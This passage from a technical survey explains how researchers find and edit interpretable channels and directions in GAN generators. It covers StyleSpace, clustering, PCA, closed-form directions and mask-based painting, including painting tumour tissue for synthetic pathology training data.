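Squaring the size of the region gives small regions more weight, on the reasoning that covering a small region is better evidence of precision. Suppose a channel's map covers 180 of 200 hair cells and 6 of 8 ear cells. Dividing the overlap by the region's size would give 0.90 for hair and 0.75 for the ear. Dividing by the square gives 0.0045 and 0.094, so the channel counts as an ear channel.

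They repeated this for 1,000 images. A style channel counts as locally active if the same region ranks first in most images and at least twice as often as any other region.

| Training images | Style channels on feature maps | Locally active | Most common regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 (30.9%) | clothes, hair |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 (15.3%) | windows, wheels |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 (7.8%) | bed |

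A style channel scales a feature-map channel by the same factor everywhere, but its effect can still be local, probably because the feature-map channel is active only in one region. Doubling a value of 5 in the hair makes a large difference, while doubling a value near 0 in the background makes almost none. A style channel can therefore strengthen or weaken something where the feature-map channel is already active, but it can't put an earring on only one ear or move it elsewhere.

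A gradient map shows where a style channel acts but not what it does, so someone has to change the channel's value and look at the resulting image. For each region of the face, Wu and colleagues judged that between four and ten of the ten most localised channels controlled something meaningful. Separate channels controlled the ear's visibility, its shape and the presence of an earring.

### Finding an attribute from a few examples

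Some users want a particular attribute, such as grey hair, and have no use for a list of everything that affects the hair. For them, Wu and colleagues compare the style channels of 10 to 30 images that show the attribute with the average over all generated images. For each example they subtract the overall mean of channel u and divide by its overall standard deviation. They then score the channel by how large and how consistent the differences are:

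θᵤ = |mean of the differences| / standard deviation of the differences

Suppose three faces with grey hair differ from the average by 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 on one channel, and by −1, 2 and 5 on another. The mean difference is 2 for both. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 3, so the scores are 4.0 and 0.67, and the first channel is the better candidate.

Like the calculation of a steering vector, this one subtracts one average from another. A steering vector is the whole difference, but Wu and colleagues use the difference to pick out single entries. They also don't need examples without the attribute, because they use the average over all images instead. InterFaceGAN, an earlier method that looks for a direction in w, needs about 10,000 examples with the attribute and 10,000 without.

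To check the ranking, they collected 1,000 examples of each of 26 facial attributes and inspected the 30 highest-scoring channels for each attribute by hand. They found at least one channel that cleanly controlled the attribute in 16 cases, and in 14 of those the top-ranked channel did so. They then tried smaller sets of examples for sideburns, smiling and grey hair. With 20 examples and a search limited to channels active in the right region, a confirmed channel was among the top five more than 92 per cent of the time.

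The comparison of means found no such channel for the other 10 attributes. Several of them, including "young" and "high cheekbones", tend to occur together with other features. Youth, for example, involves wrinkles, glasses and grey hair, each of which has its own channel. The failures for arched and bushy eyebrows had a different cause, since the gradient maps had already turned up a clean channel for each.

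### Measuring disentanglement

Wu and colleagues chose style channels after comparing their disentanglement, completeness and informativeness scores with those of z and w. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) gives the formulas. A simple model learns to predict each of K attributes from a code with L entries. That model provides a table R, where Rᵢⱼ is the share of the prediction of attribute j that depends on entry i. The shares for each attribute add up to 1.

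- Disentanglement is high if each entry matters for only one attribute. For entry i, it is 1 minus the entropy of row i, after rescaling the row to add up to 1. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to entries that matter more.
- Completeness is high if each attribute depends on only one entry. For attribute j, it is 1 minus the entropy of column j, and the overall score is the plain average.
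- Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

The logarithms use base K for rows and base L for columns, which keeps the scores between 0 and 1.

A code with three entries might represent two attributes, grey hair and glasses. If entry 1 alone predicts grey hair, and entries 2 and 3 each contribute half of the prediction for glasses, disentanglement is 1 because no entry predicts both attributes. Completeness is 1 for grey hair and 1 − log₃2 ≈ 0.37 for glasses, which averages to 0.68. If entry 1 alone predicts both attributes, completeness is 1 and disentanglement is 0, because changing the hair would always change the glasses.

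Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces with StyleGAN2 and used classifiers to score them for 31 attributes. In *Third Time's the Charm?*, Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues (2022) repeated the measurement on StyleGAN3. The table shows disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, in that order.

| Code | Entries in StyleGAN2 | StyleGAN2 | StyleGAN3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 512 | 0.31 / 0.21 / 0.72 | 0.37 / 0.27 / 0.80 |
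| w | 512 | 0.54 / 0.57 / 0.97 | 0.47 / 0.43 / 0.94 |
| Style channels | 9,088 | 0.75 / 0.87 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 0.76 / 0.99 |

Nearly all the information about the attributes is already in w, as its informativeness shows. The style channels mainly separate this information better. This fits the generator's design, in which every entry of w feeds into the style channels of every layer.

The size of the gap is less certain, because the style channels have almost 18 times as many entries as w, and extra entries alone can raise the disentanglement score. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) built artificial codes with all the factors deliberately mixed. The score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 entries per factor to about 0.80 with 10.

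One of Wu and colleagues' comparisons largely avoids this problem. If each layer receives a separate w, the combined code has 9,216 entries, close to the 9,088 style channels. It scored 0.54 for disentanglement and 0.64 for completeness, against 0.63 and 0.81 for the style channels. The style channels still scored higher, but by less than in the comparison with a single w. The two comparisons used different images, so the smaller gap is only a rough guide to how much the number of entries matters.

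The disentanglement score can also be too low. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) points out that entropy penalises an entry that reflects one attribute well and all the others weakly and equally. With 31 attributes, an entry that puts 70 per cent of its importance on grey hair and 1 per cent on each of the other 30 would score only 0.52, although most people would call it a grey-hair control.

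A more direct test is to make an edit and measure its side effects. Wu and colleagues changed gender, grey hair or lipstick by a fixed amount, as judged by a classifier, and averaged the changes in the other attributes. For all three edits, changing single style channels disturbed the other attributes less than InterFaceGAN and another earlier method did.

### What each search needs and can miss

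| Search | Needs | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| GAN Dissection | a segmenter with a class for the object | structures without a class, and objects spread over many channels |
| StyleSpace, gradient maps | a segmenter for broad regions, and someone to inspect the channels | channels that affect several regions or the whole image |
| StyleSpace, examples | 10 to 30 images with the attribute, and their style channels | attributes that need several channels at once |

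Of these methods, GAN Dissection depends most on which classes the segmenter has. One channel in a living-room generator responded consistently to letterboxing, the white stripes at the top and bottom of some images, but it received no confident label because the segmenter had no class for such stripes. A channel for a type of cell nucleus would also go without a confident label if the segmenter had been trained only on photographs of rooms and streets. StyleSpace's gradient maps need a class only for the region where the attribute appears, which is how a segmenter with a class for "ear" could lead to a channel for earrings. The search by example needs no classes, but someone must already have the attribute in mind and collect images of it.

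Segmenters also make mistakes on images unlike their training images. When Bau and colleagues examined an older generator that produced less realistic bedrooms, the segmenter labeled parts of the images as sky, ground and buildings. They removed these false labels by leaving out every channel whose most strongly activating images had an FID of 55 or higher.

All three searches score channels one at a time, although GAN Dissection later adjusts the channels' weights together. They could therefore miss a structure that depends on a combination of values, none of which is distinctive alone. An activation vector copied from the generator contains the whole combination, even if the structure it produces has no name.

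## Finding useful vectors without labels

GAN Dissection and StyleSpace start from something a person already has in mind, such as a class that a segmenter can label or a set of example images. Researchers can also look for regularities in the generator's activations or weights first, then change an image along each one to see whether the effect is worth naming. This can reveal structures that have no name yet, but researchers can't choose which ones they find, so a user who wants eyes may get fur, lighting and camera angle instead.

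### Clustering activation vectors

Collins, Bala and colleagues (2020), in *Editing in Style*, sorted StyleGAN's activation vectors into groups of similar ones. They generated 200 random images and recorded the feature maps. A 32 by 32 map has 1,024 positions, so 200 images supply 204,800 vectors. After rescaling every channel to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, they pooled the vectors and applied spherical k-means:

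1. Choose K starting directions, called centroids, each a vector of length 1.
2. Assign every activation vector to the centroid with which it has the highest cosine similarity.
3. Replace each centroid with the average direction of the vectors assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

The algorithm receives no information about where each vector came from, but when Collins and colleagues coloured each position by its cluster, the colours formed coherent regions. At the first 32 by 32 layer, the clusters matched eyes, noses and mouths in faces, and beds, pillows and windows in bedrooms.

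A person has to choose the layer and the number of clusters, because the algorithm doesn't determine either. Collins and colleagues tried several combinations and kept the one whose regions looked most like objects. They then named each cluster by looking at five to ten images and merged clusters that covered the same part. This takes minutes and only has to be done once per generator.

The clusters could also help with Herdt and Maass's display procedure, since drawing only from the eye cluster would supply eye vectors every time. Collins and colleagues used their clusters for something else, namely to transfer the look of one part from a reference image to a target image. For this they needed to know which channels matter for which part:

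M(k, c) = (sum of x² over all positions in cluster k) / (number of positions in all images)

Here x is the rescaled value of channel c. Every channel has a variance of 1, so its M values add up to 1 across the clusters, and M(k, c) is the share of the channel's activity that falls inside cluster k. For example, a channel with only four positions might have the values 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Their squares are about 3, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.33, which add up to 4. If only the first position belongs to the eye cluster, the channel's share for eyes is 3/4 = 0.75. A channel unrelated to eyes still gets a small share, roughly equal to the fraction of the image that eyes cover.

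The transfer changes StyleGAN's style channels, the factors that scale each channel across the whole map. For each channel,

new factor = target factor + q × (reference factor − target factor)

With q = 1 for every channel, the target would turn into the reference. To change only the eyes, q must be high for eye channels and 0 for the rest. Collins and colleagues rank the channels by M and set q to 1 from the top down. Each channel adds 1 − M, the share of its activity outside the part, to a running total, and they stop when the total reaches a limit. If four channels have M values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.05 and the limit is 0.3, the first two add 0.1 + 0.2 and reach it. Channels with an M of 0.1 or less stay unchanged however high the limit is. In practice, the limits were between 20 and 100 and had to be tuned, mostly to suit the target image and the part.

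A style channel acts wherever its feature-map channel is active, so the two images need not line up. A bed's appearance carried over between rooms seen from very different viewpoints, whereas pasting pixels or activations would have put the bed in the wrong place. But because the channel acts across the whole image, it also causes side effects. Changing a bed also changed a picture on the wall, and editing a nose slightly altered the rest of the face. A transferred window also did not always resemble the one in the reference.

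FID rose from 4.4 to 5.4 for faces and from 2.8 to 4.5 for bedrooms. But FID is a poor guide here, because pasting activations from one face into another also gave an FID of 5.4, even though the results were visibly misaligned.

### Splitting feature maps into parts and appearances

Clustering puts each position in exactly one group, so it can't describe a patch that is partly skin and partly shadow. It also finds parts but not new appearances for them, so the transfer needs a reference image. *PandA* (Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues, 2022) learns both the parts and a set of appearances from the feature maps.

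They arrange a feature map as a table Z with one row per channel and one column per position, so that each column is an activation vector. They then approximate it as a product of three smaller tables:

Z ≈ AΛPᵀ

- Each column of A is an appearance, a list of C numbers like an activation vector.
- Each column of P is a part, a map with one number per position, none of them negative.
- Each entry of Λ gives the amount of one appearance in one part.

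All images share A and P, and only Λ differs between them. For a 512 × 16 × 16 map with 512 appearances and 8 parts, Λ has 4,096 entries, compared with 131,072 in the map.

The journal version, *Bilinear Models of Parts and Appearances in Generative Adversarial Networks* (Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues, 2024), gives the coefficients as Λ = AᵀZP. Substituting this into the product leaves only A and P to learn, by minimising the total reconstruction error over many images:

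Σᵢ ‖Zᵢ − A(AᵀZᵢP)Pᵀ‖², with P ≥ 0

A good reconstruction requires the columns of P to be close to orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two is near zero. If no entry is negative, the terms of that dot product cannot cancel, so two parts can be orthogonal only if they occupy different positions, which makes the parts local. When Oldfield and colleagues removed the non-negativity constraint, every part spread over the whole image.

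Finding A and P together is difficult, so they improve them in turn:

1. Start A with the directions in which the activation vectors are largest on average, and start P with small random numbers.
2. Keep A fixed, move P a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and set any negative entries to zero.
3. Keep P fixed and move A a small step in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

#### A worked example

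This invented map has 2 channels and 4 positions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Channel 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Positions 1 and 2 have similar activation vectors, and so do positions 3 and 4. Suppose the two parts are p₁ = (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and p₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2, and the two appearances are a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1). Λ = AᵀZP then gives these coefficients:

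| | Part 1 | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance 1 | 12/√2 ≈ 8.49 | 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Appearance 2 | 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 | 6/√2 ≈ 4.24 |

The product AΛPᵀ has rows (6, 6, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3, 3), so each position holds the average vector of its part. Four of the eight numbers are off by 1, which gives a squared error of 4. Joining position 1 with 3 and position 2 with 4 would have given an error of 31. Minimising the error therefore tends to group positions with similar activation vectors.

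To edit part k with appearance j, Oldfield and colleagues run the rest of the generator on

Z + αajpkᵀ

where pk is the part after normalisation and α sets the strength. Scaling p₁ to (1, 1, 0, 0) and adding appearance 2 with α = 3 changes the second row from (1, 1, 4, 2) to (4, 4, 4, 2). Positions 3 and 4 stay exactly as they were. The difference between positions 1 and 2 also survives, because the edit adds to the original map and not to its smoothed reconstruction. In the terms of this report, αaj is a steering vector that acts only inside part k.

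#### Where the appearances come from

The example could have used other appearances with the same result. The error depends on A only through the product AAᵀ, which stays the same if all the appearances rotate together. The objective therefore determines which combinations of channels the appearances cover together, but not the individual appearances, which depend largely on the starting point. This fits Oldfield and colleagues' observation that the factorisation also works from a random start, but the first appearances are then harder to interpret. With their usual start, early columns of A corresponded to things like skin and sky, and to background in all five generators they tried.

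The product ajᵀZ gives an appearance's strength at each position and can be viewed as a map to see what the appearance stands for. These maps were most useful for the first few columns. The method can produce hundreds of appearances, and someone has to decide which are worth keeping.

#### Images that do not line up

P assigns each part to fixed positions, which suits portraits with the eyes always in the same place, but not cars or animals in varied poses. Clustering avoids this problem because it ignores position. Oldfield and colleagues add an optional refinement that keeps A fixed and adjusts P to a single image by the same kind of steps. At one layer, a hundred steps took 127 milliseconds and moved the parts onto the face or animal in that image.

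Users can also redraw a part by hand. When the eyes part was halved to cover only one eye, adding an appearance for eye size enlarged that eye and left the other unchanged. Using more parts makes each one smaller, going from regions as large as a whole face to eyebrows and teeth.

Because these edits are so precise, removing a tree does not remove the shadow it casts elsewhere. Oldfield and colleagues found that edits to feature maps produce artefacts more often than edits to the latent code. However, fitting is fast. The factorisation used in their comparison with other methods took 0.87 minutes on a 16 by 16 layer of StyleGAN2, while StyleSpace's gradient maps took 177 minutes on the same type of graphics card.

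### Principal components of many samples

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) used PCA to find directions that change the whole image.

For StyleGAN they draw a million random codes z, compute w for each and apply PCA to the results. The components form the columns of a matrix V. An edit adds some of them to the w of an image:

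w′ = w + Vx

Each entry of x is the setting of one slider, and all sliders start at zero.

BigGAN has no w, and its latent code z varies equally in every direction, so PCA on z would return arbitrary axes. Härkönen and colleagues instead apply PCA to the output of BigGAN's first linear layer, where the generator has already stretched some directions more than others. This gives directions in the feature map, which they carry back to the latent code by regression. They draw new codes zⱼ, measure how far each one's feature map lies along a component, and call this coordinate xⱼ. The matching direction u in the latent code is the one that minimises

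Σⱼ ‖uxⱼ − zⱼ‖²

The solution is u = Σⱼ xⱼzⱼ / Σⱼ xⱼ². This is a weighted sum of the codes, with positive weights for those far along the component and negative weights for those on the opposite side. Steering vectors are usually computed in much the same way from two groups of examples, one with the concept and one without. Here the weights come from each code's position along the component, so nobody has to label the images.

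Härkönen and colleagues got more useful controls from BigGAN's first linear layer than from later ones. For StyleGAN, PCA on w worked better than PCA on feature maps followed by the same mapping back to w. They give no scores for either comparison. Feature maps probably do worse partly because each position has its own entries, so PCA on a whole map treats the same eye at two positions as two unrelated patterns. Clustering avoids this by pooling the activation vectors from all positions.

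#### Layout comes first

In every model that Härkönen and colleagues examined, large changes in geometry and viewpoint were confined to about the first 20 principal components. Later components preserved the layout and changed the appearance of the object, the background or small details. In a StyleGAN2 model trained on faces, the first 100 of 512 components accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in w and were enough to describe the overall look of a face, while the other 412 made subtle adjustments.

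They tested the split on a StyleGAN2 trained on cats by fixing some coordinates and randomising the others.

| | Principal components | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Fix 8, randomise the other 504 | pose and camera stay, appearance changes | almost everything changes |
| Randomise 8, fix the other 504 | appearance stays, pose and camera change | almost nothing changes |

The columns refer to the first 8 components and to 8 directions drawn at random. Some of the contrast is expected, because eight random directions hold on average 8/512, or 1.6 per cent, of the variance, and the first 8 components hold far more by construction. That explains why randomising the components has a larger effect, but not why it changes pose and not colour. Cars, bedrooms and BigGAN's ducks showed a similar split. In faces, the first components also changed the person's identity. Härkönen and colleagues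 link this to the alignment of the training photographs, which leaves less geometry to vary. The alignment also explains why they found components that rotate a face but none that move it sideways.

#### Separating mixed components

Many components change several things at once. The second component for faces turned the head and changed the person's apparent gender. Because StyleGAN feeds w into every layer, Härkönen and colleagues could apply a component to only some layers. The second component rotated the head with little other change when they applied it to only the first three layers. The eleventh changed the hair colour when applied to only two middle layers.

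Most of the manual work is in identifying useful components. A user moves sliders, tries different ranges of layers, and names whatever looks useful. How far a component can be moved also varies. Most of the first ten gave unrealistic images beyond 2 standard deviations, while a later one that controls the roundness of the face worked up to 20.

Some effects stay mixed even after this treatment. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, probably because advertisements show sports cars that way. PCA cannot separate such pairs because it uses only variance.

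Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, replaced PCA with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose coordinates are statistically independent. On StyleGAN2 they found additional controls, such as body weight and brightness, and judged the edits less entangled with 100 components than with 20. The FID between original and edited images was 20.13 for ICA with 100 components, 25.48 for ICA with 20, and 25.26 for PCA. But FID does not measure entanglement, and leaving the images unchanged would give the best possible score.

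The gain may also be modest. Härkönen and colleagues found that the PCA coordinates were already nearly independent. Each coordinate carried about 7 to 9 bits of information, but no pair they measured shared more than 0.3 bits. Independent coordinates can still mix concepts; for example, one coordinate might both turn the head and change the hair. On a smaller GAN, raising the number of ICA components from 500 to 1,000 hardly helped.

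Entanglement is still a reason to use methods other than PCA on a GAN. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) used a tool for diffusion models instead, because its experiment required separate, nameable controls.

### Directions straight from the weights

PCA needs a large sample, and the user must then find out which component, if any, moves the object to the right. For simple layout changes, a formula can give the direction immediately. *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli, 2020) builds on the fact that the first layer of most generators turns the latent code into a very small feature map. In BigGAN this map is 4 by 4, so shifting it by one position should shift the image by about a quarter of its width.

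They write the first layer as Wz + b, where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. T is the matrix that shifts the map. The aim is to find a change q in the latent code such that

W(z + q) + b ≈ T(Wz + b)

No single q can satisfy this exactly for every image, so they minimise the average squared difference over random codes. The codes average to zero, and the terms that multiply z by q therefore drop out. What remains is the problem of making Wq as close as possible to Tb − b. The constants b are also the average feature map, so q is the change that best turns the average map into a shifted copy of itself. The solution is

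q = (WᵀD²W)⁻¹WᵀD²(T − I)b

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a map unchanged. D is a mask with zeros at the positions the shift leaves empty and ones elsewhere. After a shift to the right, for example, nothing determines what should appear in the leftmost column, so the calculation ignores it.

Suppose the map is a single row of four positions with one channel, and its average is (0, 4, 0, 0). Shifting it one position to the right gives (–, 0, 4, 0), where the dash marks the position left empty, so the required change is (–, −4, 4, 0). If raising one entry of the latent code by 1 changes the row by (0, −1, 1, 0), raising it by 4 produces the required change. In a real generator the fit is only approximate, because the code has far fewer entries than the 24,576 values in BigGAN's first map.

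Zooming works the same way with a different T. T enlarges the map by a factor of two to zoom in and keeps every second position to zoom out. A person has to specify T, but finding q requires no images or search. The resulting q applies to every image and category.

An earlier method, from *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks* (2019), learned such directions by optimisation, which took 40 minutes per direction on a large BigGAN. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues compared this method with their formula, using an object detector to measure the position and size of objects after each edit, over 100 categories. The effects were similar, and the formula was about 10,000 times faster.

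#### How far a direction goes

Adding q repeatedly eventually distorts the image, because the code moves into regions that rarely came up in the generator's training. The training photographs also limit how far the image can change. *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks* describes a daisy that moves up and down but never leaves the frame, and suggests this is because flowers in the training set are centred.

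Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues therefore follow curved paths that have a natural end. One of these paths gradually turns the code towards q without changing the code's length, like a walk along a great circle on a globe, and ends when the code points in the direction of q.

A second problem is that zooming in on a dog also moves it to the centre, because BigGAN generates small dogs anywhere in the image but large ones mostly in the middle. Following a narrower circle, which changes only the zoom direction and one unimportant direction, reduced the average sideways shift to 0.01, compared with 0.06 to 0.10 for other paths, but made the zoom slightly weaker.

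#### Directions that nobody specified

Directions can also be computed from the weights without choosing a transformation first. Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, look for the unit vector n that changes the first layer's output most. They maximise ‖Wn‖², where W is the layer's weight matrix. The solutions are the eigenvectors of WᵀW, ordered from largest eigenvalue to smallest. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues derive the same directions in a different way, and computed all of them for a large BigGAN in 327 milliseconds. For StyleGAN, Shen and Zhou use the weights that turn w into style channels, at whichever layers they want to study.

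On a linear first layer, this should agree with PCA. If the entries of z are independent and have equal variance, the variation in the output depends only on W, so sampling estimates what W already determines. *OptGAN* (2022) also describes Shen and Zhou's method as approximately a PCA of the weights. In practice, however, Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues found that the PCA directions overlapped and often repeated the same effect, and that their own directions changed the image 64 per cent more on a measure of perceived difference. Sampling error or a different choice of layer could explain these differences.

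When directions are ranked by the size of their effect, small but meaningful changes come far down the list or not at all. PCA has the same weakness. In a Progressive GAN for faces, Shen and Zhou found no direction for glasses. The closest candidate raised a classifier's score for glasses by only 0.09, but changed the gender score by 0.55 and the age score by 0.46. InterFaceGAN, which learns from labelled examples, raised the glasses score by 0.24, though it also changed the gender score by 0.37.

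A direction that changes the image a lot may not change it in a meaningful way, so someone still has to look through the candidates. Shen and Zhou asked ten people to judge the top 50 directions at StyleGAN's coarsest layers, and only 10 for cars and 15 for churches were judged meaningful.

### Choosing a method

None of these methods needs labelled images. They differ in where an edit acts and in what it can change. The fitting times come from different machines and generators, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

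| Method | Where it acts | What it changes | What a person supplies | Time to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, Collins and colleagues | one part, with some side effects | appearance of the part | names for clusters, a reference image | minutes of inspection |
| Factorisation, Oldfield and colleagues | chosen positions | appearance at those positions | number of parts, choice of appearance | 0.87 minutes (StyleGAN2) |
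| PCA, Härkönen and colleagues | whole image | layout in about the first 20 components, then appearance | range of layers, names for directions | 2 minutes (StyleGAN), 1.5 hours (BigGAN) |
| Shift and zoom formula, Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues | whole image | layout | the transformation | under a second |
| Largest effect in the weights, Shen and Zhou | whole image | layout or appearance, depending on the layer | names for directions | under a second |

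## Painting structures into an image

Once a display has shown what an activation vector stands for, a user can put that structure in a chosen place. Herdt and Maass do this by writing the vector into part of a feature map and leaving the rest as it was. They call this painting and control it with a coloured mask:

1. Build a library of activation vectors whose displays show useful structures, and assign a colour to each.
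2. Draw a mask the size of the image, keeping one colour for areas that should not change.
3. Shrink the mask to the grid of the chosen layer by nearest-neighbour interpolation, so that each position on the grid takes the colour of a single mask pixel.
4. Run the generator up to that layer and overwrite the activation vector at each coloured position with the library vector for that colour.
5. Run the remaining layers.

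The mask only determines where each vector goes and never enters the network. Shrinking the mask with nearest-neighbour interpolation matters because other methods average neighbouring colours. Along a border between red and blue, they would produce purple, which has no vector in the library.

GAN Dissection also allowed painting, but it changed only a few chosen channels, and doors painted into the sky did not appear. Herdt and Maass replace the whole vector and argue that this lets them paint a structure into any context, although the surrounding vectors still influence the result. They published seven painted images, all from their tissue generator, and did not report a success rate.

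### Painting tumours into tissue

Painting on the tissue generator's 6 by 6 layer reduces a mask of about 2.4 million pixels to 36 cells of 256 by 256 pixels. Each cell takes its colour from one of its 65,536 mask pixels, so a line 100 pixels wide may disappear or grow to 256 pixels. This is precise enough to paint a region of tumour but far too coarse to paint a single nucleus.

Four of the seven published images share the same noise input and differ only in the painting. The other three share a painted vector but use new noise each time, so they differ from one another but all follow the mask. Four of the seven show Merkel cell carcinoma, a skin cancer.

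The generator's unusual design probably explains why new noise changes the image without disturbing the painted layout. The generator is a U-Net, a type of network with skip connections, and these connections bring in features of the noise after the painted layer. The painted vector probably fixes the type of tissue, while the noise features vary the arrangement of cells within it.

The generator's other input, a stored summary of a real tissue image, enters before the painted layer, so painting removes its direct influence from the coloured cells but not from the others. The training images show tissue in different stains, and the activation vectors seem to encode the stain as well as the tissue. The fully trained generator normally uses one stain throughout an image, but painting a vector from a differently stained image can put two stains side by side. A separate library of vectors for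 each stain would be a simple fix. Herdt and Maass think such mixtures could also be useful for testing how a tumour detector handles unusual combinations.

### Generators trained on masks

The more common way to generate an image from a mask is to train the generator on masks from the start. Park, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Image Synthesis with Spatially-Adaptive Normalization*, trained a GAN on photographs paired with masks that label every pixel. Their method, SPADE, first normalises each channel and then rescales and shifts it by amounts that depend on the mask m:

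new value = γ(m) · (h − μ)/σ + β(m)

Here h is the value of one channel at one position, and μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation. A small convolutional network computes γ and β from the mask separately for every position, whereas StyleGAN's style channels apply the same factor across the whole map.

Earlier generators took the mask as an ordinary input, and normalisation could erase it. Suppose a convolution turns an all-grass mask into the value 3 at every position and an all-sky mask into 7. Normalisation subtracts the mean, leaving 0 everywhere in both cases, so the later layers receive the same input for grass and sky. SPADE applies the mask after normalisation, which preserves the difference. Park and colleagues tested this on ADE20K, a collection with 20,210 labelled training images and 150 classes. A segmenter's labels for SPADE's images matched the mask at 79.9 per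 cent of pixels, compared with 69.2 per cent for pix2pixHD, an earlier generator.

SPADE applies the mask at every resolution, so it can follow much finer outlines than a 6 by 6 grid can, and it needs no library of vectors. But it needs a labelled mask for every training image. Park and colleagues used an existing segmenter to draw the masks for 41,000 landscape photographs instead of drawing them by hand. This is possible only if a segmenter for the subject exists. With painting, a person only has to identify the vectors in the library, and can add a new structure by adding one vector.

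Herdt and Maass present this as a way to generate images from masks without annotated training data. That is true of the StyleGAN2 models they study, but the summaries for their tissue generator come from part of a segmentation model trained to detect different types of tumour, so annotated tissue probably contributed to that generator indirectly.

### Painted masks as training labels

Herdt and Maass want more training data for models that separate tumours from healthy tissue. A painted image comes with its own mask, which could serve as the label. They propose this use but do not train a segmentation model on painted images. They expect painting to work well only for tileable vectors, whose structure fills an area naturally.

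Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *PathoPainter*, using a diffusion model instead of a GAN. They keep the background of a real tissue image and redraw the tumour inside its labelled outline. A summary vector from another image of the same tumour type guides the new tumour's appearance. They then ignore any pixel labelled as tumour in the new image that a segmenter trained on real images does not recognise as tumour.

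Adding these images to the real ones improved tumour segmentation on all three datasets they tried. With 20 slides from CAMELYON16, a breast cancer dataset, the IoU rose from 75.69 to 77.69 per cent. They also tested weakened versions of the method on 8 slides of another breast cancer dataset:

| Training images | IoU |
|---|---|
| Real only | 62.33% |
| Real and synthetic, full method | 63.67% |
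| Without the filter | 61.62% |
| Tumour summary from the same image | 61.87% |
| Summary of the whole image instead of the tumour | 61.28% |

The differences are small, but all three weakened versions did worse than using no synthetic images, so badly aligned or repetitive images can apparently reduce performance.

Masks on a 6 by 6 grid would align poorly with the generated structures. If someone paints a tumour into a block of 512 by 512 pixels and the generated tumour stops 32 pixels short of each edge, the IoU between the mask and the tumour is 448² / 512² ≈ 0.77. Almost a quarter of the pixels labelled as tumour are then wrong.

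An alternative is to generate the image first and read the labels from the generator's activations. In *Histopathology DatasetGAN*, Rizvi, Cicalese and colleagues (2022) trained a version of StyleGAN2 on kidney biopsies, and a pathologist outlined the structures in 36 generated images. The team used 16 of these to train a small classifier to predict each pixel's label from the activations at that place. On 16 test images, the average Dice coefficient, an overlap score with a maximum of 1, was 0.92. However, accuracy varied widely by structure, from 52 per cent for arterioles to 83 per cent for glomeruli, the kidney's filters. Some generated structures resembled two kinds at once, so the pathologist also had to choose between labels. Painting to request a tumour and then using a classifier to find its exact outline might work well.

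Variety matters as well as alignment. In *Assessment of Conditional Diffusion Model for Synthetic Histopathology Image Generation*, Kahaki, Li and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models with SPADE layers to produce tissue images from masks of cell nuclei. They compared several quality scores for the synthetic images with the performance of a nucleus segmenter. The Inception Score, their measure of variety, had a correlation of only 0.07 with segmentation performance when they computed it in the usual way, with a network trained on ordinary photographs. The correlation rose to 0.61 with networks trained on tissue images. They conclude that variety matters more for this purpose than the realism of individual images. The estimate is rough, since the reported p-value of 0.012 implies only about 16 data points. If it holds, anyone painting training data should use fresh noise and several vectors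 for each type of tissue.

### Copying a region from another image

Painting repeats a single vector, but an eye or a mouth needs different vectors in a particular arrangement. Suzuki, Koyama and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Controllable Image Synthesis with Internal Representation Collaging*, copy the whole arrangement from the feature map of a reference image. Their method, feature blending, computes a new map from the base map F₀ and one or more reference maps F₁, F₂ and so on:

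new F₀ = Σᵢ Mᵢ ⊙ Uᵢ(Fᵢ)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Mᵢ contains the weight of map i at each entry, and the weights of all the maps add up to 1. Uᵢ is an optional shift that moves a whole map by a chosen number of positions, for example to place a mouth from the left of the reference in the centre of the base image.

If the base vector at a position is (2, 0) and the reference vector is (6, 4), a reference weight of 0.75 gives 0.25 × (2, 0) + 0.75 × (6, 4) = (5, 3). A weight of 1 copies the reference vector, and a weight of 0 leaves the base vector unchanged. Painting is the special case where every position of the reference map holds the same vector and every weight is 0 or 1.

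The effect depends on the layer. Blending only at the layer closest to the input changed a dog's body shape but kept its fur texture, while blending at later layers, those closest to the finished image, changed the texture but kept the shape. The regions needed only rough alignment, but changing only the later layers tended to produce artefacts when the base and the reference had very different shapes.

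In feature blending, the user selects a region without specifying which features to transfer, so everything in that region is transferred. Someone who wants another dog's open mouth may also get the colour of its muzzle. Suzuki and colleagues suggest using GAN Dissection to select the relevant channels and blending only those.

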